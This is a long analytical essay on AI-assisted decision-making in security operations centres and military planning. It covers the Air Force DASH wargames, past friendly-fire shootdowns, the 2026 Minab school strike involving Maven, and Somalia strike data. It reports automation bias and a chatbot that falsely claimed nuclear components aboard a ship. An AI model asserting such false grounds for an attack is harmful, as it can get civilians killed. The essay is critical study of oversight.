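The most active users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time, compared with their own estimates of how long the work takes by hand. An earlier test of the agent on eight alerts also found a saving of about 40%, but the researchers handled every alert twice, and the second attempt benefited from the first. The saving was similar on first attempts alone, which took an average of 16 minutes by hand and ten with the agent, but that comparison covers only four alerts each.

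Analysts became much more willing to use the agent once it attached screenshots of its sources. They could then check a claim at a glance without repeating the search. The screenshots make AI-assisted work faster, but they don't help if an agent closes an alert and nobody opens it.

The same gap limits what an agent can learn from analysts. Albanese and colleagues' apprentice improves when an analyst corrects it, and Microsoft's agent can adjust its verdicts on emails in response to feedback. But analysts mostly correct the cases they see. If the agent wrongly closes a case involving a new kind of attack, nobody corrects it, and it will probably close the next such case too. A blind sample or a staged attack can provide that correction if someone feeds the result back to the agent.

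## Does faster planning with AI produce better decisions?

In a SOC, AI mostly reduces the number of cases that people look at. In military planning it tends to give people more to review, because software can write far more courses of action than a staff can, and someone has to choose among them. The best public evidence comes from the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which began in 2025. They leave little doubt that AI produces options faster than people do, but the Air Force has released almost nothing about whether people choose better as a result.

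### What happens in a sprint

According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force uses a model that divides command and control into 52 choices, and each sprint in 2025 dealt with one part of that model. Over about two weeks in Las Vegas, programmers from several companies and one military team worked beside serving battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The programmers wrote small software tools for the chosen part and revised them as the battle managers tried them in simulated battles.

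In the first sprint, the battle managers fought one scenario with only their usual tools and training, then a similar one with the new software, and assessors compared the results (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Henley works in public affairs for an Air Force command and control wing, so many of the published figures come from the organisation that ran the experiments.

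| Round | Step tested | People without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what can and should be done about each unit or object | Baseline only | Decisions seven times as fast, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon system to a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write a whole course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of options viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best system |
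| MASH, May 2026 | All three steps in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes, by one officer's account | Five or six tasks in that time, by the same account |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions against targets and write courses of action | No figures | No figures |

Two officers disagree on how much faster the AI was in the second sprint. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) attributes the figures in the table to Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force. By his figures, the software finished its batch 120 times as fast as the staff and wrote each option 400 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times as fast.

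The AI's options were about as accurate as people's, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%. The mistakes could be subtle. In the general's example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud cover.

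MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) joined the three steps. One company's tool recommended actions, a second ranked the weapon systems for each action, and a third added the supporting forces. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that Space Force personnel took part as operators for the first time. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said in early July that the analysis was still "ongoing" and described only "initial trends" towards faster decisions and more viable options.

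When tools are chained, their errors accumulate. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and nobody catches mistakes between them, the chain is right 73% of the time. An executable plan takes 13 steps in the Air Force's model, and at 97% accuracy per step, a chain of that length would be right only 67% of the time. People can check the work between steps, but each check uses up some of the time saved.

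Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* dates the latest round to July 2026. The rules of engagement changed during the simulated battles, and a Space Force officer led the crew. Henley says in the U.S. Space Force's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (8 September 2026) that developers and operators saw performance measurements during each trial. This helps developers fix a tool quickly, but if the measurements are mostly of speed and the number of options, it also encourages them to build tools that produce more options sooner.

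### Reading the 97%

The third sprint has the most impressive result, but it rests on an uneven comparison. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, compares the best AI system's score of 97% with a typical human score of 48%. It would be fairer to compare the average AI score with the typical human score, or the best AI system with the best human crew. Selecting the highest score also favours systems that were lucky. If six tools each had an 80% chance of solving any given problem and each attempted 20 problems, the highest score would be about 91% on average.

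Ohlund described several other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. They had to use unclassified imitations of their normal networks and data.

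A staff could easily face unfamiliar problems in a war, so this was a reasonable test, but it doesn't show that half of what planners produce in their usual jobs is unusable. The winning company had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form its software could read. Part of its lead may come from this preparation, which could have helped the human planners too.

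The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The result is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making mistakes like choosing an infrared weapon in cloudy conditions. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

The public accounts omit the number of crews and plans, and the criteria judges used to decide whether a plan was viable. The missing criteria matter more than the missing sample sizes, because a gap as wide as 48 to 97% would be hard to attribute to chance even with a few dozen independent plans on each side. Such secrecy is common, and Park, Shim and Kim (2026) observe in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that security restrictions make it hard to assess how mature any country's military planning systems are.

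### From a viable option to a good decision

A commander's chance of ending up with a viable plan depends on how well people choose among the options, as well as on the share of options that are viable. Suppose a staff writes three options, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable. The chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or 86%. With three options from the best AI system, it is practically 100%. The AI therefore raises the chance of choosing a viable plan by 14 percentage points if the commander can always recognise one, and by 49 points if the commander picks at random. The Air Force hasn't released a figure for how well people choose, so the true gain is unknown. Options from one crew probably share mistakes, so the human figure of 86% is likely to be too high.

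A viable plan can still be a poor one. Two plans may both destroy the target even though only one puts a tanker aircraft at risk. An experienced officer might also propose a better plan that the software didn't generate, but a count of viable plans wouldn't show that it was better.

The Air Force may already have some of the missing data. The first sprint measured how fast people and software reached decisions together, and the second sprint's final demonstrations compared the speed, quantity and quality of work by teams with and without AI. But the main figures from the second and third sprints describe the software's output.

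### Choosing among 300 options

In the second sprint, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. A person reviewing one tool's output in the same hour would have about 0.6 seconds per solution. At a more realistic 30 seconds each, reviewing the solutions to a single problem would take two and a half hours.

The tools ranked their options, often with reasons, and battle managers chose from the list without reviewing every option. Someone with three minutes per problem could spend 36 seconds on each of the top five options, leaving the other 295 unreviewed. A bad ranking can therefore hide the best plan, just as a SOC's filter can hide an attack.

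Having many options can still be useful, even if the software's ranking is mediocre. Suppose the true merit of plans has a standard deviation of one point, and the software's scores contain random errors of the same size. On average, the top-scoring plan will be 0.6 points better than a typical plan if there are three to choose from, 1.1 points better if there are ten, and about 2.0 points better if there are 300. This assumes the plans are really different, and 300 variations on one airstrike would be equivalent to far fewer distinct plans.

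The same calculation shows why the highest-ranked plans need the closest checking. In each case, the software's score overstates the winning plan's advantage by a factor of two, because errors in a plan's favour move it up the ranking. For example, the software may rank a plan that ignores the clouds above one that sends a second aircraft with a different sensor, because the first appears to need fewer resources.

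People may also choose worse when they have more options. Ward's (2023) research review, *Choice, Uncertainty, and Decision Superiority*, found that more information and choice made people more confident, but could also make deciding harder and lead to poorer outcomes. The harm was smaller when people were familiar with the options and greater when decisions were difficult and complex. The third sprint's problems were both complex and unfamiliar, so they are the kind for which a long list of options is most likely to do harm.

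Overload could also cancel one of AI's most attractive benefits, its ability to suggest options the staff would not have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that a battle manager who needs to investigate something thinks first of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. But *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that people with too many ideas to evaluate rely more on mental shortcuts that are biased against novel ideas. Mucheberger also admitted lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. Someone without that training may reject a good satellite plan, or approve one with a flaw that a specialist would notice.

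Better screening reduces the number of options people must review, though perhaps not by enough. *Innovating with Generative AI* describes research by Kireyev and colleagues on 153 contests that drew over 74,000 ideas. By combining a language model's ratings with past ratings by human experts, the organisers could have found every finalist while reviewing 28.4% fewer entries. Most of that reduction came from reweighting the experts' ratings. A similar reduction would still leave a battle manager with about 215 of the 300 options to review.

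Generating fewer and more varied options is probably the better remedy. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends a short list of clearly different options, with the most likely one first and sometimes preselected. Preselection may suit a phone app, but in a strike cell it would make the machine's choice even easier to accept. A cell could instead ask for three different kinds of plan, such as a bomber strike, a missile launched from a ship and jamming the target's radar. According to *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), how to group many computer-generated plans so that a commander can compare them is still an open research question.

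The commander may see only a small part of the list. Ohlund pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, and so puts together options for a general. He wants software to help present "the highest quality menu of decisions". The general then inherits the earlier choices, as Annett and Giordano warned, and in this case a junior officer made some of them and the software made others.

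### What the operators gained

The people who used the tools mostly liked them. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical at the start of the third sprint, but told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. This is believable and suggests how faster planning could lead to better decisions. If correcting a draft takes seven minutes and writing a plan from scratch takes 19, the officer has 12 minutes left to look for flaws or consider what the enemy will do.

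A team can also use the saved time to do more work. At MASH, Captain Adam Sochia said that the tool let the crew finish five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. That comes to about ten minutes per task, and there is no sign that the crew examined each plan more closely. The week of practice in between may explain part of the improvement.

Operators' growing trust is weaker evidence of better decisions, since Ward found that confidence can rise while decisions get worse. A starting point can also limit the options people consider afterwards. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) cites research in which people who saw AI-generated images while developing ideas fixated more on particular designs and thought less divergently.

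*Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes a chess experiment that measured players' choices both with AI help and after it stopped. Players who received recommended moves improved most at first, but made more mistakes and took longer on the unaided moves that followed. Players who received only a signal to pay attention improved less at first but played better afterwards. Both kinds of help produced better results than no AI. For a crew that may lose its network mid-battle, a tool that points out which task needs thought could therefore be better than one that supplies the plan.

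### An experiment that would compare whole teams

DASH compares people with and without a tool, so it can't show whether a smaller headquarters or a different division of roles would produce better decisions. Laboratory research doesn't answer this either, because most of the experiments that Hughes and Habli reviewed pair one person with one AI system.

At the US Naval Postgraduate School, Hocevar, Kemple and colleagues tested three military command structures on the same simulated joint mission. Two came from computer models that minimised the need for coordination, and the third was more traditional, divided by function. A later study by Hocevar, *Autonomous vs. Interdependent Structures*, varied how complex and predictable the tasks were. That variation matters because, as Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) explain, teams divided by function have clear responsibilities but struggle to shift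 work when one member becomes a bottleneck. Teams whose members each handle every kind of task need to share less information when uncertainty is high.

A modern version could give the same battles to five kinds of team:

| Team | Who proposes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | A full staff | The commander |
| Case-by-case approval | The staff and an AI adviser | An officer approves each action |
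| Pre-set limits | AI | AI, within limits the commander wrote beforehand |
| Small staff | A few officers and their agents | One of those officers |
| Separated roles | One group working with AI | Another officer, who records a view before seeing the ranking |

All five teams would receive the same cleaned-up data and equal practice. Some battles would allow minutes for planning and others hours, and some of the AI's plans would contain planted flaws. In one battle the AI would stop working without warning. Judges would score each order without knowing which team had issued it, and repeated simulations would estimate the resulting losses. The organisers would also count everybody who contributed, including any programmer sitting behind the operators.

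Security organisations should record separately whether the team produced a good option, whether the decider saw it and whether the decider chose it. In an invented example, an AI-supported team might produce a good option 99% of the time and show it to the decider in 80% of those cases, and the decider might choose it 75% of the time when shown it. The decisions would then be good 59% of the time. If a slower staff produced a good option only 86% of the time but always showed it to the decider, who chose it 85% of the time, 73% of the decisions would be good.

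The experiment would need about 200 independent decisions per structure to distinguish one that produces good decisions 90% of the time from one that produces them 80% of the time. But decisions by the same team tend to resemble one another, so with 20 decisions per team and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement rises to about 570 decisions, or 29 teams, for each structure. Letting each team try several structures would reduce that number, provided the order varied so that practice didn't favour whichever came last. A handful of teams would be too few to rank the structures, but could still show whether good options are more often never written down, written down but not seen, or seen but not chosen.

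## What real operations show about speed, staffing and error

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the best evidence about whole teams comes from real operations, mostly ones that went wrong. For a few of these, investigators or reporters have established who had the information that would have corrected the mistake, how much time the team had, who set the pace and which job nobody was doing. Because inquiries follow disasters, they show how errors get through a team but can't tell us how often this happens.

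| Case | Who held the correcting information | Time available | What set the pace | What the team lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Vincennes and an Iranian airliner, 1988 | The crew, on the ship's own screens | Under four minutes | The approaching aircraft, during a gun battle | Somebody to compare spoken reports with the screen |
| A Patriot battery and a British Tornado, 2003 | Units with a wider view of the airspace | About a minute | What looked like an incoming missile | A direct link to those units |
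| The school in Minab, 2026 | An intelligence analyst, and anyone with a web browser | Years | The US government | Somebody to verify the target record |
| Threat warnings for aircraft over Iran, 2026 | Holders of top-secret intelligence | Probably minutes | Iranian air defences | A quick way to pass the warnings on, which an AI tool supplied |

### Two shootdowns against the clock

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

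The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the watch team told the captain that it was a descending F-14 fighter. The combat system displayed the correct height and code but did not label the aircraft an airliner, and people drew the wrong conclusion. Kahn and colleagues' description of the crew as rejecting a correct identification by the system is therefore inaccurate. The height appeared only as a number on a small screen, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

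One operator probably picked up a military code from a different aircraft on the airfield. The team then interpreted new reports as signs of the attack they expected, which Fogarty's investigation called "scenario fulfillment". The investigation concluded that the captain might not have fired if his only information had been the combat system's data. Someone whose only job was to compare the spoken reports with the screen could have caught the mistake in seconds, well within the deadline.

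According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. The crew were overwhelmed partly because the ship had turned towards the gunboats that had fired on its helicopter. The captain could not control when the airliner approached, but had some influence over how busy the crew would be when it did.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew therefore thought they were the target, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe) system had failed. The battery's communications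 equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture available to other units. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But holding fire could have killed the crew if a real missile had been coming.

Talbert cites the 2003 shootdowns as cases in which crews trusted a machine over contradictory human observations. According to the British account, the crew that shot down the Tornado had hardly any observations of their own to check the machine against. Connecting them to someone who knew where the aircraft was would have helped more than training them to be more sceptical.

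Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the system's largely automatic way of operating and training that had taught crews to trust the software. This approach was meant for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software misclassified just one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its "missiles" would be friendly aircraft. Limits for automatic fire therefore have to change with the mix of traffic, even when the software stays the same.

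The task force wanted better identification, better links between units and more control for operators. The links probably mattered most for the Tornado, since a person had already made the decision to fire.

### A school on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Between 170 and 264 pupils were at school that morning, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that the second missile struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first.

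Counts of the dead differ. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165, and Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) gives the UN mission's figures as more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children.

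The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Livingstone cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which show that a wall was built between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found the construction ended in 2017 or earlier. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed it as part of a military site.

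In 2019 one American analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital tool that had no link to the military's targeting database, so the remarks never reached the people who planned the strike. According to the headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst noted that the building was a school, but the text, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, mentions only that the analyst flagged changes. A note that the building was a school should have taken it off the target list at once, while a note about changes would only have been a reason to check again.

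Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody updated the record. The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Much of the blame has also gone to old imagery. The New York Times reported, according to The Decoder, that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, it was recent enough to show the wall and the playground, so its age alone can't explain the mistake, and it seems likely that reviewers were confirming a label instead of asking what the building was.

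### What the accounts say about Maven

In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that an intelligence error on the target list had probably caused the school strike in Iran. Fuller accounts followed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) and in CNN reporting carried by the television station KEYT. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review also gave Bloomberg a fuller account, which Torpey summarises.

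| Account | What it blames |
|---|---|
| Former officers and others who spoke to Albergotti, March 2026 | Analysts who missed the changes in satellite images and the public evidence of a school |
| CNN's sources, in KEYT | Senior commanders who bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date |
| Officials involved in the Pentagon review, in Torpey, September 2026 | Bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on Maven |
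| Palantir, in Torpey, September 2026 | No fault in its software, because the company is not responsible for the underlying data |

The accounts mostly describe different stages of the same failure. People had put the site on a target list long before the war, and the record became outdated. The military loaded the record into Maven with other candidates, and Maven's output recommended the site as a target for the first day. Commanders approved the strike. The Decoder repeats an earlier report that Anthropic's Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. For this site, "suggested" probably means selected and ranked from a list that people had compiled. Albergotti's sources say that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, has built its list over decades.

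The officials told Bloomberg that some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. If so, they relied too heavily on Maven by taking the absence of a warning as evidence that someone or something had checked the record. This is a form of automation bias, but it did not involve accepting a machine's judgement that the building was a barracks.

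Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. Even if Palantir is right, the team had a serious fault, because the users thought the software was checking the records, the company thought the government was, and the commanders went ahead without the check. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so the same misunderstanding could recur in many headquarters.

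Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible if the system had been assigned to look. Albergotti also describes a human review, normally held 24 to 48 hours before a strike, in which anyone who noticed an anomaly could request an automated comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did. An AI check that starts only when a person becomes suspicious could not have helped reviewers who suspected nothing.

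CNN's account is the hardest to explain as a lack of information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that three sources described repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence. Two of CNN's sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. If the sources are right, the databases showed that something needed checking, and people with authority over the strikes decided to proceed anyway. Preventing that would have required, instead of a better adviser, a rule against approving targets with stale records or someone outside the strikes' chain of command who could block such targets.

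These claims come largely from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to blame the software and others to protect it from blame. Torpey reported in September that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months, but O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in March President Trump blamed Iran. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence".

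### Whether the strike faced a deadline

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor. Torpey reports that Maven had cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and that the administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault. Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for additional confirmations.

The best argument for such a pace is surprise. Once the first missiles land, leaders hide and mobile launchers scatter, so a force may gain a great deal by hitting many targets at once. The first day's strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, who would presumably have been harder to find a day later. Some of the 1,000 targets therefore had to be hit before Iran could hide or move them.

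The building in Minab couldn't move, and the United States had had at least eight years to notice that it was a school. The need for surprise set a deadline for checking, but commanders chose which buildings to include before the checking was finished. They might reasonably have worried about boats or weapons leaving the naval base next door, but they could have struck the base and left out the building whose record nobody had verified. The UN mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, so the attack did not depend on that one building.

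Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of the day's 1,000 targets were fixed sites with stale records. Postponing them would have left 800 strikes for the first day. At 20 minutes per record, checking the 200 would take about 67 hours of work. Ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts could finish in less than a day, while one would need nearly six days. Each postponed strike could go ahead once a reviewer had cleared it.

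The extra speed against fixed sites brought no clear benefit. Axios's sources said that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the Pentagon and the White House in July that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A slower campaign might have gone no better. But if a command will run short of targets in five months, it can wait until the second week to strike the doubtful ones.

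### One reviewer left at Central Command

Central Command had one person on its civilian-harm team, down from ten. Torpey reports that the number of people in such posts across the Defense Department had fallen by roughly 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Officials had warned the Pentagon's inspector general about the risk of such cuts.

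Ten people might also have missed the school. Several reviewers had looked at the site over the years without correcting the record, and the Kabul strike cell had time to question its assumptions but still made a mistake. The argument for the posts is that the people in them look for different things. An analyst trying to confirm a naval facility searches for signs of a navy, while someone whose job is to find civilians near a target has a reason to check Google Maps.

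The posts that check targets for accuracy had been shrinking for much longer. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a "moribund" career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 there were hardly any people to fill the jobs. He also saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. The military's target vetting process tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but vetting is optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

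Maven let fewer people assemble more targets, but the headquarters had also lost most of the people who would have checked for civilians, and the software did not do that job. This weakens the claim that a small staff with AI can do the work of a large one. A command that wants to cut staff after introducing AI should list every check the old staff made, including informal ones, and assign each to a named person or tested software.

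### Central Command adds more AI checking

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on a Bloomberg report from September 2026. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command has also added more open-source information about civilian activity and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Torpey quotes a person familiar with the work who says the new functions have already caught some anomalies.

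The open-source information is probably the most valuable part because it now gives the software something the original record lacks, as a list of friendly flights does for a reviewer. Checking the same outdated record again would only have confirmed it, whereas the school's own website contradicted it. The check will work less well where schools have no websites, or where an enemy puts false information online to protect a base.

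The new checks may also encourage users to rely too much on Maven, which is the mistake they are meant to correct. Before the strike, some users wrongly believed that Maven looked for contradictions. Now that it does, they have more reason to treat a record it hasn't flagged as cleared. To judge how far users can rely on the checks, the command needs to know what share of bad records the software misses. It could measure this by adding known errors, such as a clinic still listed as the barracks it used to be, to a test copy of the target list and counting how many the software flags.

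Somebody also has to resolve the flags. If the software flags 5% of 1,000 targets and an analyst needs an hour for each, the reviews take 50 hours. A command with one suitable reviewer would need more than four 12-hour days, and would be under the same pressure as in February to strike first. The simplest protection is to block each flagged strike until a named person clears it, so that a shortage of reviewers leads to fewer strikes rather than fewer checks.

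Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases either, so an error it finds may stay there and reach the next headquarters that uses the same data with different software. The analyst's 2019 note failed in this way, because a correction in one system did not change the other.

AI can introduce errors as well as find them. Torpey describes how a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely reported nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran, and US forces nearly boarded the ship. Because a false reason for an attack can get people killed, while a false objection to a target usually just takes up a reviewer's time, commands can let AI raise objections on weak evidence. They should require independent confirmation before acting on anything it reports in favour of a strike.

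### Somalia before and after Maven

We can't tell from one terrible mistake among 1,000 targets whether AI makes strikes more or less dangerous to civilians overall. Albergotti compares the debate to the one about self-driving cars, which cause some horrific accidents but fewer fatal ones than human drivers. The same comparison for strikes would require knowing how often they harm civilians with and without AI.

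In November 2026 the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept published an attempt at this. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) starts from December 2017, when the Pentagon introduced Maven's image recognition at a base in Somalia. Airwars compared its records of alleged US strikes in the two years before and after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from those counts.

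| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. The increase in deaths per strike is less certain. One in seven of the earlier strikes is about nine, and one in five of the later ones is about 31. These numbers are small enough that the difference between the two shares could be due to chance.

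Policy changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. Before that, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths without AI.

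The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under them. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven arrived would keep the rules more nearly constant, but it would leave even fewer strikes to count. The military could answer much of the question by disclosing which strikes used Maven, but that information remains classified.

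The same analysis found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and this finding is better supported. Shabibi (2026) also published the analysis in The Intercept, as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Advocates of AI targeting often promise greater precision, but the Somali record doesn't support that claim. However, the record offers little guidance on today's systems. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites, the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10%. Developers had trained them on footage from Somalia, so they may have done better there.

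Shabibi also describes a case in which Maven detected a real vehicle that human observers had missed. It was near the village of Barisha in Syria, during the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He told NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

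If Barakat's account is true, the detection was correct, but the team misjudged who was in the vehicle. The raid was under way 300 metres away, so the commander had an external deadline and a good reason to fear an ambush. Faster detection gave the team one more vehicle to judge but no information about its occupants. A team that adds a machine to detect things also needs more capacity to identify them, or it will attack more of what it detects.

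Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He also said that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm. Regular assessments after strikes would provide the missing comparison and catch mistakes like the one in Minab while other stale records were still on the list.

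### Two seconds instead of twenty minutes

The war on Iran also produced a good case for letting AI act before a person approves each step. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee in May that MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft were at risk from the first day. Top-secret intelligence could have warned their crews, but people needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it into a cockpit or a drone's control station, according to Conley's account in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026). A small team set up AI tools that converted the relevant data from top secret to secret and delivered it in two or three seconds. People were "on the loop" instead of handling every message.

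At 200 miles an hour, an aircraft flies 67 to 100 miles in the 20 to 30 minutes the old process took, far enough to enter and leave a missile battery's range. In three seconds it flies about 300 yards. Iranian air defences set the deadline, and somebody already had the right information. The tool removed a delay in passing that information on, which is what the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had needed.

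The consequences of an error also favour automatic action. An unnecessary warning may send a drone on a detour or make it abandon a mission, while a missing one may lead to the loss of an aircraft and its crew. A third kind of error, releasing a secret that could expose a source, can't be undone. The designers can limit that risk in advance by allowing the tool to release only a few fields, such as a threat's type and position, and leaving out how anyone learned of it.

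Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. The Air Force has not published the data, and counting aircraft saved requires estimating how many Iran would have shot down without the tool. Crews might have avoided some of the threats anyway, using their own sensors. Conley's figures for the delay are more convincing, because a team can directly measure how long a message takes to arrive.

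The tool could also create a new kind of overreliance. A crew used to receiving warnings within seconds may treat a screen with no warnings as proof that the route is safe, even if the link has failed or the intelligence agencies have missed a launcher. The cockpit needs to show when the last update arrived and whether the link is working. The Gettysburg's watch team needed the same information about their IFF.
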